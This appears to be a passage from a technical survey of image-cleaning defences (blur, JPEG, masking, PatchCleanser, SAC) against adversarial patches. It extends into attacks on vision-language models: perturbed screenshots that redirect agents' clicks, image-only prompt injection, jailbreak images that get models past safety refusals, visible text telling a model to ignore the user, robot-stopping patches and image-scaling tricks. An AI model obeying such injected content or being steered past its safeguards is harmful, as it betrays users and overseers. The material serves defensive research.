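JPEG, smoothing and LGS, the gradient-threshold method from the previous section, help against the oblivious attack but lose nearly all their benefit against the adaptive one. SAC scores just one point lower under the adaptive attack than under the oblivious one. It causes no measurable loss on images without a patch, so false alarms must be rare or harmless. On xView, a set of overhead images, SAC scored 23.2% under the oblivious attack and 22.1% under the adaptive one, compared with 5.3% without a defence and 27.2% without a patch.

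The adaptive attack ran PGD for 200 steps through the whole system, using a straight-through estimator wherever SAC applies a threshold. Liu and colleagues also tried using a smooth approximation of the completion step and passing gradients through the search over γ, but both attacks were weaker. This test is more careful than most that cleaning defences have received, but it placed every patch at random, so it does not cover attackers who choose the position.

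Training the U-Net against attacks took about eight hours on ten graphics processors. Adversarial training of the detector took 32 hours per epoch on the same machine, for ten epochs, and protected the detector much less than the U-Net did.

The evidence from printed patches is weaker because it rests on few successful attacks. On 138 photographs from APRICOT, SAC reduced the number of successful targeted attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%).

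### Patches unlike those in training

SAC did less well in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which used patches made in 13 ways, including patches that resemble dogs or cartoons. The figures below show average precision in detecting people when the patches were designed to attack only the detector.

| Defence | Mean over all tests | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | – |
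| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 seconds |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 seconds |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 seconds |

PAD (patch-agnostic defence) uses an additional segmentation model to outline the patch. It scores 15 points higher than SAC but takes half a minute per image, which is too slow for video. NutNet, published in 2024, uses a generative model of ordinary images to find regions that do not fit. It was the strongest defence in this 2025 comparison and one of the fastest.

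Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are hard to find because they differ from the patches in the training data, not because they lack fine detail. Their collection has 94 types of patch on 94,000 images, and training existing defences on it improved average precision by about 15%.

They also found that the most accurate mask does not give the best defence. NAPGuard, which uses a trained patch detector, located patches much better than any other method, but NutNet stopped more attacks even though its localisation was only average. A mask can disable a patch without fitting it exactly, and even an exact fit may leave a hole that confuses the detector. In tests with 30 printed patches, the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch.

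*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers had tested these defences, including SAC and Jedi, only on patches and not on adversarial textures, which can cover an entire garment or object. Even a perfect mask would not help much against these textures, because removing the texture removes the object too.

### PatchCleanser

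*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers one part of the image after another and compares the classifier's predictions. It doesn't need to find the patch, so it has no segmentation network for an attacker to fool.

The set of masks must contain at least one that covers the patch completely, wherever it is. Trying every position would take about 40,000 masks for a 24×24 mask on a 224×224 image, so PatchCleanser uses larger masks and fewer positions. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

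m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. A 32×32 patch covers about 2% of a 224×224 image. With six mask positions along each side, s is 33 and m is 64, so the set has 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. A patch only one pixel wider could slip between two of them without either covering it fully.

In the first round, PatchCleanser runs the classifier on the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions are the same, it outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it tests each mask whose prediction differs from the majority by keeping that mask in place, adding each of the 36 masks in turn and checking whether the prediction ever changes. If a minority prediction never changes, PatchCleanser outputs it. If none passes this test, it outputs the majority prediction.

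Suppose a patch makes the classifier label an owl "toaster". The label is still "toaster" under 34 masks, but it is "lamp" under one and "owl" under the mask that covers the patch. Adding a second mask to the "owl" image leaves the label unchanged because the first mask already covers the patch. Adding a second mask to the "lamp" image changes the label to "owl" when that mask covers the patch, so PatchCleanser discards "lamp" and outputs "owl".

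The guarantee requires that the classifier recognise the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does, a wrong answer has no way through:

- The masks can't all agree on a wrong answer, because one of them covers the patch and gives the correct answer.
- A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and gives the correct answer.
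- A wrong majority answer can't win by default, because the correct answer is then in the minority and passes the second round.

The argument makes no assumption about the patch's contents, so it covers an attacker who knows everything about the defence. Xiang and colleagues report that, with suitable classifiers, the defence correctly classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet images and guarantees a correct answer for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Unlike robust accuracies measured with attacks, 62.1% is a lower bound. An attack may or may not succeed on the remaining images.

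The loss of clean accuracy is modest. Undefended classifiers at the time reached 80% to 90%, while earlier defences with guarantees reached about 55%. The added computing time is a bigger drawback. With 36 masks, an unattacked image normally takes 36 passes through the classifier instead of one, and each minority answer adds 36 more. The worst case is 1,296 passes, so an attacker could use a patch just to slow the system down.

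A defender can use fewer masks if they are larger. Three positions along each side give nine masks of 96×96 pixels, each hiding 18% of the image instead of 8%. A classifier will recognise fewer images under these larger masks. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce the computation by allowing the two rounds of masking partway through the network instead of on the image.

The defender must also know the largest possible patch size. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) criticises PatchCleanser for this, and avoids the assumption by using methods for interpreting a model's decisions. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masking to images with several labels.

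### When the perturbation has no edges

When a perturbation covers the whole image, there is no separate region to cut out. A 64×64 mask on a 224×224 image removes about 8% of it, and the classifier still receives the other 92%, which is also perturbed. The defender can only decide which parts of the image the classifier needs.

One option is to keep the main object and blank out the background. In the linear cat-and-dog example, the clean score was +1, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered it by 3.14. Suppose the cat fills 30% of the pixels but provides 80% of the clean score. Blanking out the background reduces the clean score to 0.8 and the attack's effect to 0.94, so the answer is still narrowly "dog". With a budget of 4/255, the score would be 0.8 − 0.47 = 0.33, and the mask would correct the answer to "cat".

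If the foreground mask is correct, then unlike a blur it limits even an adaptive attacker, who can no longer use 70% of the pixels. The attacker can still use the full perturbation budget on the object, and a larger object leaves more pixels to perturb. Removing the background also lowers accuracy when the classifier relies on it, for instance to tell a boat from a shed.

### Redrawing the influential regions

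In *MSID*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Popovici (2025) describes a method that replaces parts of the object instead of removing them.

The method first divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It does this at three scales, with 100, 200 and 300 superpixels for an ImageNet photograph. It then blurs one superpixel at a time and measures how much the classifier's output changes. A weighted average combines the results from the three scales into one map of how much each part of the image influences the output.

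K-means groups the superpixels by influence, and the method masks the most influential groups. A diffusion model redraws the masked regions, using the surrounding picture and a slightly irregular grid of original pixels left visible inside the mask. These visible pixels leave marks in the result, so the last step adds noise to the whole image and uses the diffusion model to remove it.

The table gives results for 512 images per test. AutoAttack and the colour attack, which recolours objects in plausible ways, were oblivious.

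| Images and classifier | Attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 94.6% to 90.2% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Adaptive PGD with BPDA | 94.6% to 90.2% | 74.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 80.9% to 76.4% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 82.5% to 75.1% | 63.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Colour attack | 80.9% to 76.4% | 64.8% |

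The defence did nearly 14 points worse on CIFAR-10 when the attack was designed to account for it, and it would probably do even worse against a better attack. This adaptive attack used the identity function in place of the defence's gradient, and a similarly crude substitute had made DiffPure look much more robust than it was. Popovici acknowledges that testing against adaptive attacks was limited and that an attacker might exploit the influence map.

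Influence alone doesn't distinguish a perturbation from the evidence for the correct class, a problem that saliency masking also had. Removing the grid of visible pixels reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 46.7%, presumably because the diffusion model filled the gap with something other than the original object. In a simpler version that masked a fixed share of the pixels, masking 20% worked best and 30% was clearly worse.

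The best mask therefore left about four fifths of the image unchanged, including the perturbation there. An oblivious perturbation may fail once its most influential parts are removed, because the attack fitted all its parts to work together. The final step, which lightly purifies the whole image, may also contribute. The thesis does not measure that step's effect separately, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from choosing regions.

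The method is also slow. On ImageNet, computing the influence map takes about 600 passes through the classifier, one for each superpixel, before the diffusion model starts.

### Attacks on the mask

If M(x) is the mask that a segmentation network produces for an image x, an adaptive attacker looks for the δ that maximises

L(f((1 − M(x + δ)) · (x + δ)), y)

The perturbation now affects the classifier's input through both the pixel values and which pixels the segmentation network removes. The attacker can make the segmentation network miss a patch or remove something the classifier needs.

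A segmentation network can easily miss a patch, as SAC does without its extra training. Liu and colleagues added SAC's components one at a time and measured mean average precision under adaptive attacks with 100×100 patches.

| Version | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| U-Net trained on ready-made patches | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| With training against attacks on the U-Net | 40.5% | 15.4% |
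| With shape completion as well | 44.0% | 22.1% |

On COCO, an ordinary segmentation network added about four points against an attacker who planned for it. About three quarters of SAC's total gain came from training the network against attacks on itself. On xView, shape completion contributed more than this training did.

Both components depend on what a patch usually looks like. SAC still helped, but less, when Liu and colleagues limited how far the patch could differ from the pixels beneath it. The barely visible patches of *IAP* got past both SAC and Jedi, although the attack used only the classifier, not the defences, to compute them.

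Marking the wrong thing can do more damage than missing a patch. If the mask deletes a pedestrian, even a perfectly robust detector can't find them. SAC's adaptive attack could have exploited this, since it maximised the detector's error through the mask, but it controlled only one square of the image. A perturbation spread over the whole image gives the attacker far more influence over the mask.

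Adversarial perturbations can also fool ordinary segmentation networks. In the DINOv2 tests by Belousov and colleagues, PGD destroyed most of the segmentation accuracy. That attack aimed only to cause errors, but the street-scene attack by Poursaeed and colleagues made the network give nearly all pixels the labels the attacker chose. An attacker with such control could make the network label the main object as background, and a foreground mask would then remove it. Promptable models are neural networks too, so the same kind of attack applies to them in principle.

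A defender could clean the image before segmenting it. In tests by Belousov and colleagues, dithering to three levels per channel and then blurring kept the overlap between predicted and true regions at 71.4% under PGD, compared with 10.5% without cleaning, and at 64.6% under SIA. High-noise diffusion gave about 61.5% under both attacks. The attacks were not designed to counter the blur or the diffusion model, so these results don't show that segmentation would stay accurate against an attacker who accounted for them.

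PatchCleanser has no segmentation network to attack, but it assumes that the attacker changes nothing outside the patch. If the attacker also alters every other pixel by a few grey levels, no mask restores the clean image, and the guarantee no longer applies. SAC's adaptive tests make the same assumption.

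## Images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in text. Some systems also act on the answer by clicking on a screen or moving a robot arm. An attacked image can make a classifier choose a wrong label, but it can make a vision-language model break its safety rules, carry out a task the user never requested or click the wrong button.

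How well cleaning works against these attacks depends on what the attacker put in the image. Blurring can disrupt a faint perturbation but does little against words or objects that a person can see. Some images contain a hidden picture that appears only when software shrinks them, and a blur of the right width prevents it from appearing.

### Small text and small buttons

Blur costs more when an answer depends on fine detail. Suppose the middle of a small letter "m" has three black strokes, each one pixel wide, on a white background. The three-weight kernel with σ = 1 changes a row through the letter as follows:

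before: 255, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255, 255

after: 255, 185, 140, 115, 140, 115, 140, 185, 255

After blurring, the two gaps are darker than the three strokes, so the letter looks more like an "n". If the strokes and gaps are two pixels wide, the same blur leaves the strokes darker than the gaps and keeps 45% of the contrast. A wider blur does similar damage to larger letters. This fits the PaliGemma results, where blur reduced accuracy about three times as much on number questions as on yes/no questions.

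Screens contain many small details. Ran and Zhao tested models that find buttons, links and text fields in screenshots. In the 896 tasks they used for targeted attacks, the median target filled 0.8% of the screen and the smallest filled 0.018%. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, the smallest would be about 19 by 19 pixels.

### Perturbed screenshots

The two models in the study, OS-Atlas and UGround, receive a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings". They write the click position as digits, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. Other software reads the digits and clicks there. If a perturbation changes a hundreds digit by one, the coordinate moves by a tenth of the screen. Ran and Zhao's attack produced only valid positions, so no error message would have warned the user.

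An untargeted attack succeeded if the click missed the correct element, and a targeted attack succeeded if the click landed on another element chosen in advance. The attacks used only tasks the model had completed correctly without an attack. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The blur had σ = 1 and a 3×3 kernel.

| Model | Cleaning step | Correct clicks, no attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
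|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.2% | 75.1% | 44.9% |
| OS-Atlas | Gaussian blur | 80.8% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG, quality 75 | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| UGround | None | 88.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| UGround | Gaussian blur | 87.7% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| UGround | JPEG, quality 75 | 87.5% | 16.8% | 3.8% |

The blur itself probably causes some of the errors still counted as untargeted successes. Without an attack, blurring makes OS-Atlas fail on at least 4% of the tasks it had completed correctly. That could account for about a fifth of the remaining 20.9%.

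Blur weakens targeted attacks more because the click has to land in one small area. If the blur changes one important digit in the click's coordinates, the click misses the attacker's target, but it may also miss the user's. The targeted column therefore overstates how well the blur protects a user who needs the correct click.

The blur lowers OS-Atlas's accuracy by 3.4 points on unattacked screenshots and prevents about 46 wrong clicks per 100 attacked screenshots. It therefore raises average accuracy if more than about 7% of screenshots carry this untargeted attack. For UGround, the threshold is about 1%. These estimates assume that the model still fails after blurring on any task it fails without an attack.

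All these attacks were oblivious to the cleaning step, and Ran and Zhao state that the results don't establish robustness against an attack optimised through it. Two further results suggest that such an adaptive attack would do much better. On a sample of 300 tasks without cleaning, untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the full budget, still succeeded about 54% of the time on both models. The 3×3 blur also preserves 84% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every eight pixels, so an attacker with the full budget of 16/255 could get a striped perturbation of about 13/255 through the blur.

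It is unknown how strongly these two models respond to coarse patterns. On PandaGPT, however, an attacker who planned for a blur with σ = 1 raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 97.5%, although that attacker had twice the budget and had tampered with part of the model.

### Images that change the task

The perturbation can also change which task the model performs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, altered the picture but not the user's request. The attack succeeded if the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

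The perturbations were computed on one model and tested on that model and four others. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on everyday photographs from COCO. The table gives the range across the five models after each defence. TextVQA consists of questions about text in pictures.

| Defence | COCO | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 5% to 25% | 13% to 35% |
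| Small random rotation | 10% to 23% | 15% to 32% |
| JPEG compression | 6% to 13% | 7% to 25% |
| SmoothVLM | 0% to 1% | 2% to 10% |

SmoothVLM makes several copies of the image, hides random parts of each, asks the model about every copy and combines the answers. It resembles randomized smoothing but hides pixels instead of adding noise. Its low figures are encouraging, but if the image is a document, the hidden parts may include the words the user asked about.

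Yang and colleagues did not test blur, and their work gives mixed evidence about how well it would work. Their attack penalises fine patterns in the perturbation to make it less visible, and a coarser perturbation should survive blur better. But JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail, still stopped most attacks, so the attacks probably still depended on fine detail. Yang and colleagues did not design the perturbations to withstand any of these defences.

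### Images that get past safety rules

*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) tested images that make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The table shows success rates on Qwen-VL for the paper's attack and an earlier one. The noise levels are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Processing | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 8% | 9% |
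| Gaussian blur, 5×5 | 2% | 3% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 7% | 10% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.02 (5 grey levels) | 67% | 91% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 (13 grey levels) | 5% | 19% |

Li and colleagues do not give σ for either blur, and the attacks were oblivious.

Blur may not be especially suitable here, despite the low success rates after blurring. The perturbations seem to depend closely on exact pixel values, so many kinds of processing can disrupt them. JPEG compression at quality 90 usually makes little visible difference, yet it stopped nearly as many attacks as the 5×5 blur, and much stronger compression stopped no more. Changing brightness and contrast doesn't remove fine patterns the way a blur does, but reducing both by 10% lowered the new attack's success rate to 16%. Increasing both by 10% lowered it only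 to 85%.

The stated margins of error, about three percentage points, are consistent with testing 100 requests. They may not cover differences between attack images, because the method produces a single image that works with many requests. Another image could be more or less sensitive to blur.

### Perturbations made on another model

An attacker without access to a private model can compute the perturbation on a public one. Screenshots that Ran and Zhao perturbed using OS-Atlas made UGround click the wrong place 17% of the time, and those perturbed using UGround made OS-Atlas do so 39% of the time. Attempts to make the model click a specific place chosen by the attacker succeeded only 3% and 9% of the time, respectively.

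A simpler attack, designed only to change the output of the model's image encoder, transferred better in one direction. It succeeded 42% of the time against UGround, the model it was computed on, and 55% of the time against OS-Atlas. The strongest attack on a known model is therefore not always the strongest on an unknown one. These tests did not include a cleaning step.

Li and colleagues also tested adversarial images made on Qwen-VL against commercial models, but the success rates they report are inconsistent. The main text gives 52.0% for GPT-4o, 39.6% for Claude 3.5 and 54.8% for Gemini 1.5, while the appendix gives averages of 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%, respectively. Both sets of results are evidence that some attacks transfer, but the transfer rate is unclear.

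Perturbations may transfer poorly between models because models rely on different parts of an image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divided images into small squares and compared the 20% that were most important for each model. Of the squares in the top 20% for either the vision-language model LLaVA or the public image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, 11.2% were in the top 20% for both, which is no better than the roughly 11.1% expected by chance.

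Regions that matched a written caption of the picture overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 22.3%. Hiding these regions also changed the model's captions more than hiding the same number of random squares. Zhang, Bai and colleagues therefore concentrate the perturbation in these regions. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, most of the perturbation goes on the dog.

This makes the perturbation harder to remove with a mask, since cutting out the affected area would also cut out the dog. It also changes what the perturbation budget means. In this attack, ε is the average allowance per pixel instead of the maximum. The allowance for a pixel with importance M is

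rε + (1 − r)ε · M/M̄

where M̄ is the average importance over the image, and r is the share of the budget that the attack spreads evenly. Suppose ε is 8 grey levels, r is 0.5, and the dog fills 20% of the picture. If M is 1 on the dog and 0 elsewhere, M̄ is 0.2. Each background pixel may then change by 4 levels and each pixel on the dog by 24. A blur that works against an ordinary budget of 8 levels may therefore fail against this attack with the same stated ε.

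### Words and objects in the picture

Instead of adding a faint perturbation, an attacker can write an instruction in the image, such as a line of text on a web page that tells the model to ignore the user's request. The model may follow it because it reads text in images as part of its normal work.

A noise filter can't reliably separate the attacker's text from the rest of the picture, because if it leaves ordinary text readable, it also leaves attack text of the same size and contrast readable. A blur weakens both kinds of text equally, so it doesn't meet the condition for recovery described for the linear classifier.

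Blur can remove an instruction in very small letters, but it also makes other small text unreadable. An attacker can instead use large, faint letters, which blur does not remove. If each stroke is eight pixels wide and five grey levels darker than the background, a 5×5 blur with σ = 1 softens the edges but leaves the middle of the stroke five levels darker. Models differ in whether they can read such faint letters.

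Image-similarity scores don't reliably show how noticeable an attack is. Yang and colleagues compared their perturbation with an attack that added visible text. The images with added text scored closest to the originals on most measures, presumably because the text changed few pixels, but a person could read it immediately. The text also made models carry out the attacker's task less reliably than the perturbation did.

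A segmentation step could find and remove all text, but the model could no longer read a letter, a receipt or a web page. Removing only hostile instructions requires knowing what the words mean and who wrote them, which a blur or a mask based on appearance cannot determine.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to alter the content of ordinary pictures, making patches that still look natural but stop a robot from doing its job. The patches were smoother than those from earlier attacks, so they probably contain less fine detail for a blur to remove.

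In simulation, the robot model OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in view. A second model, π0-FAST, failed 14.5% and 20.8% in the same two conditions. When the attacker had full access to the model, an adversarial patch raised the failure rate to 100% for both.

Cleaning helped very little. With JPEG at quality 10, which is very strong compression, the failure rate was still 90% for OpenVLA and 100% for π0-FAST. With fewer colour levels or added random noise, it was 98% to 100%. Some of the failures under JPEG may have come from the compression itself, because the failure rates without a patch were measured on uncompressed images. But the robots made the attacker's chosen movement about as often as before, so the patch was still working.

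Han and colleagues did not test blur, and a wide blur might disrupt some patches. But a printed patch worked on a real robot arm, even though printers and cameras both soften fine detail. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed its task when someone removed the patch, and stopped again when it returned.

The patch also had to be fairly large. In one set of simulated tasks, it had a modest effect when it covered 1% of the image or less, but caused failure 77% of the time at 2% and 99% at 5%. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a patch covering 5% is about 50 by 50 pixels, easily large enough to hold coarse patterns that survive a blur with σ = 1.

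Covering the patch would work better than filtering it if the defender could find it, but Zheng and colleagues observed that natural-looking patches are hard to find. PatchCleanser doesn't need to locate the patch, but its guarantee applies to classifiers. A robot needs a different movement at every moment, and covering part of the scene may hide the object it has to pick up.

### Pictures that appear when an image shrinks

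Many systems shrink large images before the model receives them. Careless shrinking can reveal a picture or an instruction that is almost invisible in the large image.

The simplest way to shrink an image to a quarter of its width is to keep every fourth pixel and discard the rest. Suppose an attacker darkens exactly the pixels that the software will keep:

large image: 200, 40, 200, 200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 200, 40, 200, 200

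small image: 40, 40, 40

The small row is all dark, although three quarters of the large row is light. In two dimensions, the software keeps only one pixel in 16. If the attacker darkens just those pixels, the large image has an average brightness of 190 and looks light grey from a distance, but every pixel in the small image has a value of 40. The attacker can form letters in the small image by darkening only some of the kept pixels.

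Ordinary bilinear interpolation doesn't solve this. Without further precautions, it computes each pixel of the small image by averaging at most the four nearest pixels of the large one, however much the image shrinks. If the width and height both shrink to one eighth, the result depends on at most four of every 64 pixels, or about 6% of the image.

The underlying problem is aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarse one because the software takes too few samples. If the software keeps every nth pixel, a wave cos(ωx) becomes cos(ωnj), where j counts the remaining pixels. Adding 2π/n to ω adds 2πj to the angle, which is a whole number of turns, so the two waves are identical in the small image.

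For example, if an image has stripes that repeat every five pixels and shrinking it keeps only every fourth pixel, the small image also has stripes that repeat every five pixels. Each repeat now covers 20 pixels of the original, a coarser pattern that the original did not contain.

An image shrunk by a factor of n in each dimension can correctly represent only patterns with a period of at least 2n pixels in the original. Anti-aliasing removes finer patterns before any pixels are discarded. A simple version replaces each block of n × n pixels with its average. In the example with n = 4, the darkened pixel then lowers the block's value by 10 levels, from 200 to 190. With n = 8, the value drops by 2.5 levels.

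A Gaussian blur also works if its width matches the amount of shrinking. With σ = n/2, the frequency response for stripes that repeat every n pixels, which would otherwise turn into a uniform change, is

exp(−(n/2)² · (2π/n)²/2) = exp(−π²/2) = 0.007

The blur therefore removes more than 99% of their contrast, for any n. It keeps 29% of the contrast of the finest stripes that the small image can represent, and more for coarser ones. Its σ is 0.5 pixels at the small image's scale, so most of the detail it removes would have been lost or distorted anyway.

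A narrow, fixed-width blur is not enough to stop an attack on the pixels that are kept when an image is shrunk. Suppose the image shrinks to an eighth of its width by keeping one pixel from each 8×8 block, and the defender first applies a 3×3 Gaussian blur with σ = 1. If the attacker darkens only the kept pixel by 160 levels, its value still falls by 33 after the blur. If the attacker darkens the whole 3×3 block around each kept pixel by the same amount, the blur doesn't weaken the change at all, even though the attacker has left 86% of the large image untouched. Averaging over the full 8×8 block would reduce this change to 22.5 levels.

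The order of the steps also matters. Once the software has shrunk the image, the hidden letters are ordinary coarse content, and a blur affects them the same way as any other text.

Even block averaging can leave a difference between what a person sees and what the model receives, because pixel values are not proportional to the light a screen emits. From a distance, a fine checkerboard of black (0) and white (255) looks about as bright as a flat grey of 188, but its average pixel value is only 127.5. Shrinking the image by averaging pixel values would therefore turn the checkerboard into a grey about 60 levels darker than the one a person sees. Software can avoid this by converting the values to amounts of light, averaging those and converting back.
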